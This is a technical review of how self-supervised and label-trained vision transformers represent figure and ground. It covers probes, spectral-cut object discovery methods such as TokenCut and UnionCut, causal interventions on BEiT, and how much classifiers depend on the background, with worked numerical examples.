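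MAE can also represent which patches belong to the same object, at least in simple pictures. Tartaglini and Lepori's two blobs were both figure, had the same shape and colour, and were only 5 to 12 pixels apart. MAE-B had the highest accuracy of the seven networks on these blobs and the second highest on open curves (95.3%). The probe had the same quadratic form as the one that nearly failed on ADE20K, so that form alone can't explain the near-failure. The choice of layer doesn't explain it either, because Li, Salehi and colleagues probed every layer and MAE stayed close to the baseline in all of them.

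The images are the most plausible remaining difference. Blobs have flat colours and clean outlines, while a dog in a real scene has a dark nose, a pale belly and perhaps a collar. A network that recognises dogs can link these parts, and masked training may encourage this less than image labels, captions or self-distillation do. But no study has changed only the images. The blob experiment also used a smaller network, and MAE-B scored 80.7% on COCO photographs, so it doesn't fail on all real scenes.

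How Li, Salehi and colleagues prepared the images may also matter. They gave DINOv2 whole pictures but cut the pictures into crops of 224 × 224 pixels for networks with smaller inputs. Patches in different crops can't exchange information, and they can have the same position code even though they come from different places in the picture. For MAE, a crop has 14 × 14 patches, so if the crops don't overlap, only about 12% of random pairs in a 37 × 37 grid lie in the same crop. CLIP and the supervised network could still link patches across crops by the kind of object they show. MAE may depend more on position, and *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding* found that its key vectors cluster largely by location. Nobody has reported testing this explanation.

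The very low scores are a reason to suspect a technical problem. Singal's pairs of patches from one object tend to be closer together than pairs from different objects, so if a network's vectors encode position, a probe should score clearly above an AUROC of 0.54. The software may be the cause. MMing (2022), a Hugging Face forum user, found that Hugging Face's version of MAE gave different outputs for the same image until they set the masking ratio to zero. Li, Salehi and colleagues list a Hugging Face checkpoint for MAE. If masking stayed on, or if the patches came out in a different order, the probe would have learned from mismatched vectors and labels. MMing compared averages over all patches, which can't reveal a change of order. There is no direct evidence that either problem affected the binding studies.

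Two versions of the binding paper also differ on MAE. The abstract on the NeurIPS website lists MAE among the networks in which binding emerges reliably, while the version with the results above reports markedly weaker binding in MAE.

Like MAE, networks trained with the DeiT-3 method do much better on figure and ground than on pairs. DeiT-3-B labels 97.9% of patches correctly as figure or ground at its best layer, but the two DeiT-3-trained transformers that Adeli and colleagues tested scored only 70.6% and 72.2% on pairs at the last layer. Those two may score higher on pairs at earlier layers. The clearest test would run both probes on every layer of the same networks, with uncropped pictures and masking turned off, first on photographs of one object and then on scenes with several.

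## What can be segmented without any mask labels, and why does it emerge in training?

Some trained vision transformers can produce a rough mask of the main object in a photograph without a probe. A fixed procedure divides the image into two regions using the model's attention weights or the similarities between its patches. This rules out the possibility that a probe learned the division from its training masks. But the procedure still needs another way to decide which region is the figure.

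### DINO's attention maps

The best-known example is the original DINO. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, looked at how the class token, the extra vector that summarises the picture, distributes its attention in the last layer. *Image Segmentation in Foundation Model Era* (2024) writes the score of patch j in one attention head as

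αⱼ = q(class) · kⱼ

where q(class) is the class token's query and kⱼ is the patch's key. After the usual softmax, Caron and colleagues kept the patches with the largest weights until these made up 60% of the total, and measured how well the resulting mask overlapped with human masks for PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of everyday photographs. The table gives the intersection-over-union for two small transformers.

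| Patch size | Random weights | Trained on image labels | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 22.0% | 27.3% | 45.9% |
| 8 pixels | 21.8% | 23.7% | 44.7% |

Even a useless map scores well above zero on this measure. If attention is spread evenly, keeping 60% of it means keeping 60% of the patches, more or less at random. If the object fills a quarter of the picture, the intersection is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 of the picture, the union is 0.6 + 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.70, and the score is 21%. The label-trained networks did only slightly better than this.

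According to *Efficient Self-supervised Vision Transformers for Representation Learning* (2021), DINO's attention picks out the foreground object even when the query comes from a background patch. If attention only linked similar patches, a patch of grass would attend to other grass instead.

*Teaching Matters* applied the 60% rule at every layer and found that other self-supervised networks, including MoCo (which learns to match different views of a picture), the masked autoencoder MAE and BEiT, can produce maps about as good as DINO's. The label-trained network and CLIP were much worse in the later layers but closer in the early and middle ones. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) also found that DINOv2 gives better masks than CLIP or the label-trained DeiT III. It attributes the difference largely to artefact patches, which attract attention without showing an object.

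Attention maps are still a poor way to find objects. Different heads pick out different objects and parts, so someone has to choose a head. *Unsupervised Object Localization in the Era of Self-Supervised ViTs* (Siméoni, Zablocki and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to choose. One is to use the head that does best on a whole dataset, which requires labels. The other is to pick the head for each image whose mask overlaps most with the other heads' masks.

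### Cutting a picture in two

Most later methods compare patches with each other instead of with the class token. Siméoni and colleagues explain that in DINO, two patches of the same object have similar vectors, and so do two patches of background, while an object patch and a background patch do not. The methods usually take the patches' keys from the last attention layer and rescale each to length 1, so that the product of two keys runs from −1 to 1. They treat the patches as points in a network of connections, where the strength of the connection between patches p and q is

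a(p, q) = 1 if f(p) · f(q) ≥ δ, and ε otherwise

Here f(p) is the rescaled key, δ is a threshold and ε is zero or a tiny number.

TokenCut and Deep Spectral Methods divide this network with a normalised cut. *Falcon* (2025) gives the quantity to minimise as

Ncut(S, T) = cut(S, T)/vol(S) + cut(S, T)/vol(T)

where S and T are the two groups of patches, the cut is the total strength of the connections between them, and the volume of a group is the sum of its patches' degrees. A patch's degree is the total strength of all its connections. Dividing by volume discourages the method from cutting off a single patch just because it has few connections.

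Suppose a picture has only four patches, two on a dog and two on grass, with these similarities:

| | Dog 1 | Dog 2 | Grass 1 | Grass 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Dog 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Grass 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Grass 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Using the similarities directly as connection strengths, every patch has a degree of 2. Three possible cuts give:

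- Dog against grass: the cut is 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 and each volume is 4, so Ncut = 0.4/4 + 0.4/4 = 0.2.
- One dog patch against the rest: the cut is 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.0 and the volumes are 2 and 6, so Ncut = 1/2 + 1/6 = 0.67.
- One patch of each kind on each side: the cut is 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.8 and each volume is 4, so Ncut = 0.9.

The best cut separates the dog from the grass. A real picture has far too many possible cuts to try them all, so the methods solve an easier problem in which each patch gets a number y instead of a side:

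(D − A)y = λDy

A is the table of connection strengths and D is a table with the degrees on its diagonal. The solution with the smallest λ gives every patch the same number, so it doesn't divide them. The solution with the next smallest λ gives the division, which in the example is y = (1, 1, −1, −1), with λ = 0.2.

But y = (−1, −1, 1, 1) solves the equation equally well. The dog and the grass are interchangeable in the table of similarities, so no calculation on the table alone can determine which is the figure. To identify the figure, a method needs some asymmetry between the two groups and an assumption about which side of that asymmetry is the figure.

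### Naming the figure

LOST, TokenCut and Deep Spectral Methods all rely, in different ways, on the figure having fewer connections than the ground. LOST defines a patch's degree as the number of patches whose similarity to it isn't negative, and uses the patch with the lowest degree as its seed. From the 100 patches with the lowest degrees, it selects those similar to the seed. The mask consists of all patches whose total similarity to the selected ones isn't negative, so LOST doesn't need to compute a cut.

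TokenCut (with δ = 0.2 and ε = 0.00001) splits the patches at the average value of y and takes the side with the largest absolute value as the figure. Deep Spectral Methods adds colour information to the connections, splits the patches at zero and takes the smaller region as the figure.

TokenCut's rule may seem unrelated to size, but it isn't. The solution y always balances, in the sense that

Σ d(p)y(p) = 0

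where d(p) is the degree of patch p. Suppose a picture has 40 dog patches and 156 grass patches, and each patch is connected to all patches of its own kind and practically none of the other. The dog patches then have a degree of 40 and the grass patches 156, which makes the volumes 40² = 1,600 and 156² = 24,336. If the grass patches have the value −1, the dog patches must have the value 24,336/1,600 = 15.2 for the sum to be zero. The dog has the lower degree, the larger absolute value and the smaller area, so all three methods pick it.

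If the dog instead fills 120 of the 196 patches, the volumes are 14,400 and 5,776, and the grass has the larger absolute value. All three methods then label the grass as the figure, even though the cut separates it perfectly from the dog. They can also be wrong when the image has no figure. In a picture of an empty beach, the best cut may separate the sand from the sea, and the methods will then label one of them as an object.

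FOUND avoids assuming anything about the object's size by looking for the ground first. It takes the patch that gets the least attention from the class token, labels every patch with a similarity of at least 0.3 to that patch as ground, and treats the rest as figure. This can work even when the object fills most of the picture, but it can fail when the background has two very different parts. If the least attended patch lies in the sky, a lawn that doesn't resemble the sky may be labeled as figure.

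| Method | What it reads in the last layer | Which region it calls figure | A typical reason for choosing the wrong region |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO attention | Class token's query, patch keys | The most attended patches | Clutter or artefact patches attract attention |
| LOST | Patch keys | The region around the least connected patch | An unusual background patch has few connections |
| TokenCut | Patch keys | The side with the largest absolute value of y | The object is large |
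| Deep Spectral Methods | Patch keys, plus the picture's colours | The smaller region | The object is large |
| FOUND | Class token's attention, patch keys | Everything unlike the least attended patch | The background has several distinct parts |

### Letting the patches vote

Wu, Moemeni and Caleb-Solly (2025), in *Ensemble Foreground Management for Unsupervised Object Discovery*, replaced these rules with a vote called UnionCut. It divides a picture into 784 patches (28 × 28) and uses each one as a seed. For each seed, it separates the patches that resemble it from the rest, using last-layer DINO keys and a different cut that doesn't divide by volume. Each patch on the seed's side gets a vote, and the patches with few votes become the figure.

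This works because ground patches attract more of each other than figure patches do. On COCO photographs, a ground seed gathered on average 55% of the ground patches and 5.6% of the figure patches. A figure seed gathered only 20% of the figure patches and 12% of the ground patches. If g is the fraction of the picture that is ground, the expected share of votes is

- 0.550g + 0.122(1 − g) for a ground patch
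- 0.056g + 0.198(1 − g) for a figure patch

The ground patch gets more votes whenever the ground covers more than 13.4% of the picture, so on average the vote should still identify the figure correctly when the figure fills 86% of the picture. On ECSSD, a collection of photographs with salient objects, the ground has to cover at least 18.6% for the vote to be correct.

Wu and colleagues call the method mathematically robust, but the calculation has weaknesses. The four percentages are averages over photographs that mostly have plenty of ground. They could be different in pictures dominated by one object, but the evidence for those is a few examples. The votes also aren't independent, because all 784 use the same keys.

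Judging by the paper's numbers, LOST's rule also seems less fragile than the example of the idealised dog implies. When Wu and colleagues replaced the cut with a simple test for positive similarity, a ground seed selected 88% of the ground patches and a figure seed selected 66% of the figure patches. Since similarity is mutual, the number of seeds that select a patch is the same as its degree in LOST. Ground patches have the higher average degree as long as the ground covers at least 20% of a COCO picture, or 36% of an ECSSD one. The background seems to be more uniform than the figure, which helps identify it even when it isn't larger. However, LOST depends on the single least connected patch, which could be an unusual bit of background.

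UnionCut also inverts its mask if the supposed figure covers all four corners. The true figure doesn't cover all four corners in at least 99.8% of the pictures in the seven datasets Wu and colleagues checked. But the rule raised the object discovery score by only 0.2 points on one dataset and by 0.1 or less on two others.

### A linear probe without human masks

UnionCut takes about 10 seconds per image, so Wu and colleagues trained a faster version, UnionSeg, to imitate it. UnionSeg is a linear probe with 385 trainable parameters on a small, frozen DINO network. Its training labels come from UnionCut and its own earlier predictions, not from people.

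On 2,913 VOC photographs, the average intersection-over-union with the human masks was 60.9% for UnionCut and 65.7% for UnionSeg, which is trained on UnionCut's output. UnionSeg can do better than UnionCut because UnionCut makes different mistakes in different pictures, and a probe with so few parameters can't reproduce them all, so it has to learn a direction that works for most pictures. FOUND's final version also trains a linear layer on its own rough masks.

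This is good evidence that the figure-ground direction is in the network and not just in the human masks used to train ordinary probes. The evidence still depends on some human input, because UnionSeg learned from photographs that people had collected for research on salient objects. Researchers could also use labelled test sets to see which vectors and thresholds worked.

MOVE relies less on appearance to define the figure. It trains a segmentation head on DINO's features, cuts out the region the head marks, and fills the hole with a masked autoencoder. It then pastes the region back in a slightly different place. If the mask missed a dog's tail, the result shows two tails, and another network learns to detect such duplicates. A good mask therefore has to contain something that could move on its own in front of a background that continues behind it, which is close to how psychologists define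 a figure.

### How well do these methods work?

Researchers often score the methods by CorLoc, the percentage of pictures in which the predicted box overlaps with a labelled object's box by more than 50% intersection-over-union. Siméoni and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers*, report these scores:

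| Method | Features | VOC 2007 | VOC 2012 | COCO 20k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EdgeBoxes | Edges in the picture | 31.1 | 31.6 | 28.8 |
| Attention map | DINO | 45.8 | 46.2 | 42.1 |
| LOST | DINO | 61.9 | 64.0 | 50.7 |
| Deep Spectral Methods | DINO | 62.7 | 66.4 | 52.2 |
| TokenCut | DINO | 68.8 | 72.1 | 58.8 |
| TokenCut with UnionSeg | DINO | 69.7 | 72.7 | 62.6 |
| FOUND | DINO | 72.5 | 76.1 | 62.9 |
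| MOVE | DINO and MAE | 76.0 | 78.8 | 66.6 |
| TokenCut | DINOv2 | 16.2 | 18.3 | 11.9 |
| TokenCut | DINOv3 | 26.0 | 30.3 | 19.8 |
| TokenCut with selected heads | DINOv3 | 30.8 | 36.0 | 23.4 |

VOC pictures generally contain a single large object, while COCO pictures often contain several. Adeli and colleagues note that LOST and TokenCut succeed when a scene has one salient object. UnionSeg improves TokenCut most on COCO, where identifying the figure is presumably harder. It improves CutLER even more, which looks for several objects per picture and sometimes mistakes background for an object. On the DUTS test set, UnionSeg raised CutLER's overlap with human masks of salient objects from 46.5% to 61.4%.

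A correct box is much easier to get than a correct mask. On DUTS, TokenCut's masks overlap with human-labelled masks by only 57.6%. Many published scores include a refinement step that moves the mask's outline to nearby changes in colour, which raises TokenCut's overlap to 62.4%. This gain comes from the pixels, so it isn't evidence about what the network represents.

### Newer features, worse cuts?

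TokenCut does surprisingly poorly with DINOv2 and DINOv3, scoring below EdgeBoxes with either network, even though linear probes on both networks' features separate figure from ground very accurately. *DINOv3* also reports that DINOv2 fails at object discovery, but finds that the DINOv3 network outperforms its predecessors by 5.9 CorLoc points on VOC 2007.

The two results for DINOv3 probably differ because the researchers used different features from the network. The *DINOv3* paper attributes its result to the network's clean output feature maps, while Rawlekar and colleagues' baseline uses the keys from all heads of the last layer. Keys that worked well in the original DINO may not work well in its successors. TokenCut's threshold of 0.2 could also be a problem. If all keys in a new network shared a large common component, the similarities in the four-patch example might rise from 0.1 and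 0.8 to 0.3 and 0.9. Every pair would then be above the threshold, so the cut would have no basis for separating the patches.

Rawlekar and colleagues improved the scores by choosing which heads to use. For each head in every layer, they computed how similar the patches' queries are, did the same for keys and values, and averaged the three results. For each picture, they then sorted the heads into five clusters and kept the cluster with the most heads from the last layer. When they analyzed a 12-layer network on 4,000 COCO pictures, this cluster often included heads from the three layers before the last one, while 4 of the last layer's 12 heads rarely belonged to it.

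With DINOv3 on VOC 2007, using only the selected heads of the last layer raised the score from 26.0 to 27.5, and adding the selected heads from other layers raised it to 30.8, so useful information about objects isn't confined to the last layer. The finding that it is most concentrated there is partly circular, because the number of last-layer heads determines which cluster counts as object-centred. Using the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers would show how much of the gain comes from the selection and how much from averaging over more heads. Combining queries, keys and values worked better than using any one of them alone. Individually, keys worked best, then values, then queries.

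### How can a probe succeed where a cut fails?

Label-trained networks have poor attention maps in their late layers, but probes separate figure from ground about as well in these networks as in DINO. One reason is that probes can use earlier layers. Another is that a probe can ignore most of a patch's vector, whereas comparing whole vectors uses all of it.

Suppose each patch has a vector of two numbers. One number is 1 for figure and −1 for ground, and the other is 3 in sunlight and −3 in shade:

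| Patch | Vector |
|---|---|
| Dog in sunlight | (1, 3) |
| Dog in shade | (1, −3) |
| Grass in sunlight | (−1, 3) |
| Grass in shade | (−1, −3) |

The cosine similarity between the two dog patches is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, while between dog and grass in sunlight it is (−1 + 9)/10 = 0.8. A normalised cut would therefore separate sunlight from shade, but a linear probe with weights (1, 0) would label every patch correctly.

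Now suppose another network uses ±3 for figure and ground and ±1 for light. The similarity between the two dog patches is then 0.8, and the cut separates the dog from the grass. Both networks contain the same information, and a probe can separate figure from ground perfectly in either, but the cut finds the figure without mask labels only in the second.

DINO seems closer to the second network, because much of the difference between its keys is between figure and ground. MAE may be closer to the first, with position in place of light, since its keys cluster largely by location. Rawlekar and colleagues also found signs of objects across MAE's layers, but its maps were much noisier than DINO's. As with k-means, a failed cut is weak evidence that the division between figure and ground is absent, but a successful one shows that it is both present and prominent.

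### Why does training produce the separation?

Training is clearly necessary, since *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* found that probes do much worse on networks with random weights. It's less clear which part of training matters.

**Consistency across crops.** DINO's student has to match its teacher across different crops. The loss is

Σₓ Σₓ′ H(P(teacher, x), P(student, x′)), where H(a, b) = −Σᵢ aᵢ log bᵢ

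Here x is one of two large crops, which typically cover more than half of the picture, and x′ is any other crop, including several small ones. P is the list of probabilities that the network outputs. The student can do this well by representing what the crops have in common, which in most photographs is the object.

It makes sense for the class token to attend to the object in the middle of a picture and ignore the rest, because two large crops always share the middle but rarely share a corner. A square crop with half the area of a square picture has sides 71% as long, so it always includes the centre. It includes a point 5% of the way in from two neighbouring edges only if its offsets from both edges are small enough, which has a probability of (0.05/0.29)², or about 3%.

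This may well explain why DINO's attention maps are so clear, but it can't be the only cause, because MAE and BEiT don't learn by matching crops and their attention maps can be about as good. Caron and colleagues also trained DINO without the small crops, which lowered its nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet from 72.8% to 67.9%, but they don't report how this affected the masks. In their view, masks seem to emerge with self-supervised methods in general, whereas good nearest-neighbour classification depends on specific ingredients such as the small crops.

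The argument about crops only works if the object is usually in the middle of the photograph, as it tends to be in ImageNet. Siméoni and colleagues describe work by Lv and colleagues, who found that DINO's features are noisy on cluttered scenes and fine-tuned the network on more complex pictures. This raised the CorLoc score on COCO to 63.5, compared with 58.8 for TokenCut on the original features. But the fine-tuning also introduced new training objectives, so the more complex pictures may not be the reason for the gain.

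A cleaner test would train the same network twice, once on photographs with a central object and once on equally many scenes without one, and compare the cuts and the probes. Caron and colleagues trained a DINO network on 1.2 million pictures of landmarks, which could roughly serve as this test, but they report only how well it finds other pictures of the same landmark. The best evidence that the content of the pictures matters is still the masked autoencoder trained further on texforms, although that experiment didn't measure figure and ground.

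**Image labels as weak supervision.** The label "dog" doesn't give the dog's location, but a network trained to predict it from thousands of photographs can learn to use the dog's region and mostly ignore the lawn. However, probes find figure-ground separation in networks trained with and without such labels. Label-trained networks have poor attention maps, probably because their class token can use any evidence that helps predict the label, including the background or a few distinctive parts of the object, such as a dog's snout, without attending to the whole animal.

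Training a network to predict hidden content could explain why figure and ground separate in MAE and BEiT. To fill in a missing patch on the edge of a dog, the network has to represent where the fur ends and what continues behind it. Predicting future frames has a similar effect in PredNet. Reconstruction can't explain the separation in DINO, which doesn't have to reconstruct anything. Under each explanation, grouping the parts of a picture that belong together makes the training task easier, so several tasks could lead to the same division for different reasons.

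*Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers* (2023) tests the effect of architecture most directly. It trained a transformer called CRATE on image labels and found that the attention maps outlined objects much more cleanly than those of a standard transformer trained on labels. CRATE is a "white-box" network because its designers derived each layer from an explicit goal. The attention step compresses the patch vectors towards a few simple subspaces, and the next step makes them sparse, with most entries in each vector close to zero.

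The CRATE result shows that clear attention maps require neither self-supervision nor DINO's teacher-student setup. But CRATE differs from a standard transformer in several ways, and it's hard to say which one matters. One candidate is that each CRATE head computes queries, keys and values with the same weights. Its attention scores therefore measure how similar two patches are in that head's subspace, and any grouping of patches shows up in the attention map. A standard transformer computes queries and keys with separate weights, so the same grouping could exist without appearing in its attention map.

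The paper also claims that a standard transformer trained on image labels doesn't learn to segment. That is true of its attention maps but too strong for the network as a whole, given how well probes do on the DeiT-3 networks. CRATE may therefore have made an existing separation easier to see instead of creating a new one. Training linear probes on every layer of CRATE and the standard transformer would help distinguish these possibilities.

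Finding objects without mask labels doesn't require attention either. FreeMask, another method that Siméoni and colleagues review, uses a convolutional ResNet-50 trained without labels. It compares the vector at each of many positions with the vectors elsewhere in the image, turns each set of comparisons into a candidate mask, and keeps the best masks. Caron and colleagues also acknowledge that self-supervised convolutional networks contain segmentation information, but say that extracting it requires dedicated methods.

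## Does the network use the separation to compute its output?

A network can carry an accurate figure-ground signal that has no effect on its output. Suppose the output depends on a patch's vector f only through u · f, where u is a fixed set of weights, and a probe reads figure and ground from w · f. If w is at a right angle to u, adding any nonzero multiple of w to f changes w · f but not the output. The signal could be a by-product of another computation, such as comparing textures to recognise materials. Showing whether the signal affects the output therefore requires an intervention.

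### Readable but unused

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives an example from outside vision, a small transformer trained to process sequences of nested brackets. A probe could read the nesting depth from the model's vectors fairly well. Removing the depth signal did not reduce accuracy on the harder test sequences, but blocking attention to the most recent unclosed bracket made accuracy collapse. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) similarly found features that changed a probe's readout without changing the model's behaviour, although other features influenced both.

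Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches between what probes could decode and what affected the output in a 12-layer vision transformer fine-tuned to count black squares and rectangles. They used activation patching, which copies a vector from one image's run into another's at a chosen layer, then runs the remaining layers. In one test, they copied a square's vector from an image with two objects into an image that contained only that square. In the middle layers, this changed the answer from 1 to 2, although probes could recover the count from such vectors only poorly. In the final layers, probes on the object patches were over 90% accurate, but copying the vectors no longer changed the answer, apparently because the class token had already collected the information needed for the count. So the layer where a probe best separates figure from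 ground isn't necessarily the layer where that separation most affects the output.

The intervention also has to be scored on the network's output. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) removed the direction that a probe used to read depth from a vision transformer, and the probe's average error rose by 49% to 165%. Removing a random direction changed it by less than 1%. But if w has length 1, removing it gives

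f′ = f − (w · f)w, so w · f′ = 0

for every patch. The probe has to fail, whether or not the network uses depth. A random direction in a space with hundreds of dimensions is almost at a right angle to w, so removing it has to be nearly harmless. Random directions are a useful control, but only if the experiment measures something other than the probe.

### How BEiT fills in a notch

Arnold and Gröbner intervened on the predictions of BEiT, a network that learns to fill in hidden image patches. It chooses from a fixed codebook of visual tokens, each standing for a small piece of image. Their 10,000 test images each show a black dart, a four-sided shape with a notch like an arrowhead's, on a white background. The darts vary in position, orientation, size and angles.

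The smallest convex shape that contains a dart is a triangle. If S is the dart and H(S) is the triangle, the notch is

M = H(S) \ S

which means everything in the triangle that isn't in the dart. Arnold and Gröbner hid the patches covering the notch and had BEiT fill them in. Filling them with black completes the triangle, which they count as a preference for convexity. Filling them with white keeps the notch, as the visible parts of the outline suggest. BEiT reliably completed the triangle.

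To locate the source of this preference, they calculated how much each attention head directly favours black over white:

attribution = (oᵀW)[figure] − (oᵀW)[ground]

Here o is what the head adds to the residual stream at the hidden patches, and W converts a vector into a score for each visual token. "Figure" means the tokens that depict the black completion, and "ground" means those that depict white background. If a head adds 0.9 to the figure score and 0.4 to the ground score, its attribution is +0.5, which favours the triangle. A negative value favours the notch. Each component only adds to the residual stream, so researchers can calculate its share of the final scores separately if they ignore the last rescaling step.

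When the same calculation is applied to the whole residual stream after each layer, the median stays close to zero until the last layer, where it shifts clearly towards the triangle and the values vary much more from dart to dart. Arnold and Gröbner think the bias builds up gradually and then crosses a threshold. That is hard to reconcile with the formula, which has no threshold. If the stream's score jumps at the last layer, something that layer adds should have a large attribution, yet they found no significant direct effect for the attention or MLP part of any layer. The rescaling step or a few extreme darts may explain the discrepancy.

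Most heads in the early layers barely favour either the triangle or the notch, but head 9 in the first layer (L0H9, counting from zero) consistently adds a little in favour of the triangle. Heads in the later layers have strong, opposing preferences. Some, such as L9H6, favour the notch, but those that favour the triangle have a larger combined effect.

### Turning down one head

Arnold and Gröbner then multiplied the output of L0H9 by a factor α:

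o ← αo

Setting α = 1 changes nothing, and setting α = 0 removes the head's contribution. They compared BEiT's probabilities for the visual tokens with two ideal answers, a complete triangle and an intact dart, using Jensen-Shannon similarity, which measures how closely two probability distributions agree. The probabilities were normally closer to the triangle, but with α = 0.3 they were closer to the dart, and the example reconstructions kept the notch.

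This is causal evidence that L0H9 affects how BEiT fills the gap. The head's direct contribution is too small to determine the answer, so most of its effect presumably comes from changing what later layers do. Attribution doesn't measure such indirect effects, so it could also miss other influential heads.

It's less clear that L0H9 is special. Arnold and Gröbner tried factors from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.1 on several candidate heads, one at a time, but report results only for L0H9. If turning down any other first-layer head also made BEiT keep the notch, the cause might be general damage to its processing. A good control would apply α = 0.3 to each of the other first-layer heads and also check that BEiT still fills in ordinary gaps correctly.

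A bigger problem is that the convex answer is always black, so a preference for convexity looks the same as a tendency to continue the nearest dark area. The notch is a triangle with two sides against the black dart and one against the white background, so more than half of its edge touches black. L0H9 is also in the first layer, where each vector encodes little more than its own patch's pixels and position. The head can pass information about nearby black to a hidden patch, but it can hardly have computed that the completed shape would be convex.

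Testing white darts on a black background would show whether the head favours the figure or just dark pixels. Hiding patches just outside a straight edge, where nothing suggests that the shape continues, would show whether the head just spreads the neighbouring colour. Arnold and Gröbner acknowledge that they tested only one architecture and synthetic shapes. Their results show that researchers can steer how BEiT completes a shape, but establishing the link to convexity requires the two controls above.

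### A late decision and an early signal

BEiT's preference for the triangle appears in the last layer, whereas *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* found that figure and ground are usually easiest to decode with a probe near the middle of a network. These results are compatible because a probe can use whichever direction best separates figure from ground at each layer, while attribution always uses the one direction that raises the score of the black tokens relative to the white ones at the output.

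Suppose a middle layer gives a hidden patch the vector (1, 0) if it belongs to the figure and (−1, 0) if it belongs to the ground, and only the second number directly affects the output. A probe with weights (1, 0) always classifies the patch correctly, but the attribution is zero for both vectors. If the last layer then adds the first number to the second, the vectors become (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The attribution is now +1 for figure and −1 for ground, although the probe could already distinguish them in the middle layer.

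The studies also differ in what they measure, since the probes classify visible patches in photographs while the attribution concerns hidden patches in drawings of darts. To compare the methods directly, one could train a probe at every layer to predict from a hidden patch's vector whether BEiT will fill it with black or white. If the probe succeeded several layers before the attribution rose, the color would be determined before the network translated it into visual tokens. Success only in the final layers would mean that the color is determined late.

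### Do classifiers ignore the background?

A classifier that used figure-ground segmentation to discard the background would give the same answer whatever lay behind the object. Researchers have tested this for years. *Noise or Signal* (2020) introduced ImageNet-9, which separates objects in ImageNet photographs from their backgrounds, and found that networks could classify pictures from the background alone. It also pasted objects onto backgrounds from other photographs and defined

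background gap = accuracy with same-class backgrounds − accuracy with random-class backgrounds

Both kinds of picture are composites, so damage from cutting and pasting should largely cancel out. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022) introduced RIVAL10, a dataset of ImageNet photographs in ten classes with masks for whole objects and for attributes such as "wet" or "patterned". With these masks, researchers can degrade the object or the background separately and compare the effects.

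Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, rated how well backgrounds match objects on a continuous scale instead of sorting them into matching and mismatched. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled the holes, and pasted in other objects. They defined the distance between an object and its new background as the dissimilarity between the object's class and the class of the object it replaced, which they measured by comparing the weights that ten trained classifiers use for the two classes.

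Accuracy fell as distance increased in all 35 networks tested, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP. It dropped by about 9 to 19 percentage points from the most similar to the most dissimilar pairs. Six representative networks identified the missing object from the background alone 13.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. Accuracy was also about 12 to 16 points lower for objects on plain black, white or noise backgrounds than for the original photographs. The networks therefore rely mainly on the object but haven't learned to ignore the background.

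The steady decline depends partly on how one defines distance. Distances based on WordNet, a dictionary of word relationships, or on CLIP's text vectors gave different curves. For some backgrounds, mostly scenes with human-made surroundings, recognition became easier as distance grew.

Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, tested 40 ImageNet classifiers on composites of eight kinds of object and eight kinds of background. Li used half of the classifiers to find the hardest way to assign each object a different background, then tested that pairing on the other half with new photographs. Among the 14 held-out classifiers whose accuracy barely changed when Li pasted objects back onto their own backgrounds, average accuracy fell from 50.3% with random pairings to 43.7% with the hard pairing. Pasting alone is therefore unlikely to explain the drop.

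The table below shows how many percentage points different backgrounds changed accuracy by, compared with the same objects on plain grey. The values are averages over the 20 classifiers used to choose the pairing.

| Object | Sky | Clouds | Tree | Grass | Sea | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | −5.5 | −4.2 | −39.4 | −44.1 | −36.5 | −51.3 |
| Cat | −6.2 | −8.0 | −14.1 | −23.9 | −23.7 | −13.5 |
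| Truck | −0.5 | −1.3 | −2.3 | −18.9 | −21.4 | −6.5 |
| Train | −2.1 | −1.8 | −3.3 | −3.6 | −3.8 | 1.3 |
| Dog | −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −2.1 |

A classifier that discarded the background would show zero loss on every background. But misleading context may not be the only reason for the losses. Trucks are almost as easy to recognise in the sky as on grey, although trucks don't belong there. Airplanes are hardest to recognise in front of buildings, even though 37% of the COCO photographs with airplanes also show a building. Sky is fairly uniform while buildings are full of edges, so some of the loss may come from difficulty in finding the object. In that case, the network would be failing to separate figure from ground, rather than separating them and not using the result.

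Better classifiers had smaller drops in score. On new photographs, Li found that the 15 held-out classifiers trained only on ImageNet scored 7.2 points lower on the hardest pairing than on the average of all 64 combinations, while the five with additional training data scored 4.6 points lower. Training with captions doesn't remove the dependence on background either. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) tested several versions of CLIP on 33,000 images with varied backgrounds and found that the classes that depended heavily on the background usually did so in every version.

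### Should they ignore it?

The background can hold useful evidence, so ignoring it completely would often be a mistake. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, describe earlier work with one classifier trained on objects and another on backgrounds. The background classifier correctly labelled nearly 75% of the pictures that the object classifier got wrong.

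Their own method uses a separate detector to find the object, runs the classifier on both the cropped object and the full picture, and keeps one of the two answers. It chooses the answer from the crop if

w(crop) · p(crop) > w(top) · p(full)

where p is the classifier's confidence, w(crop) is the detector's score for how much the crop looks like an object, and w(top) is its highest such score in the picture. In one example, CLIP called a cropped car a plug with 46% confidence but recognised it in the full picture with 80%. In another, it recognised a cropped apple with 99% confidence but called the full picture a tennis ball with 89%. The method got both right.

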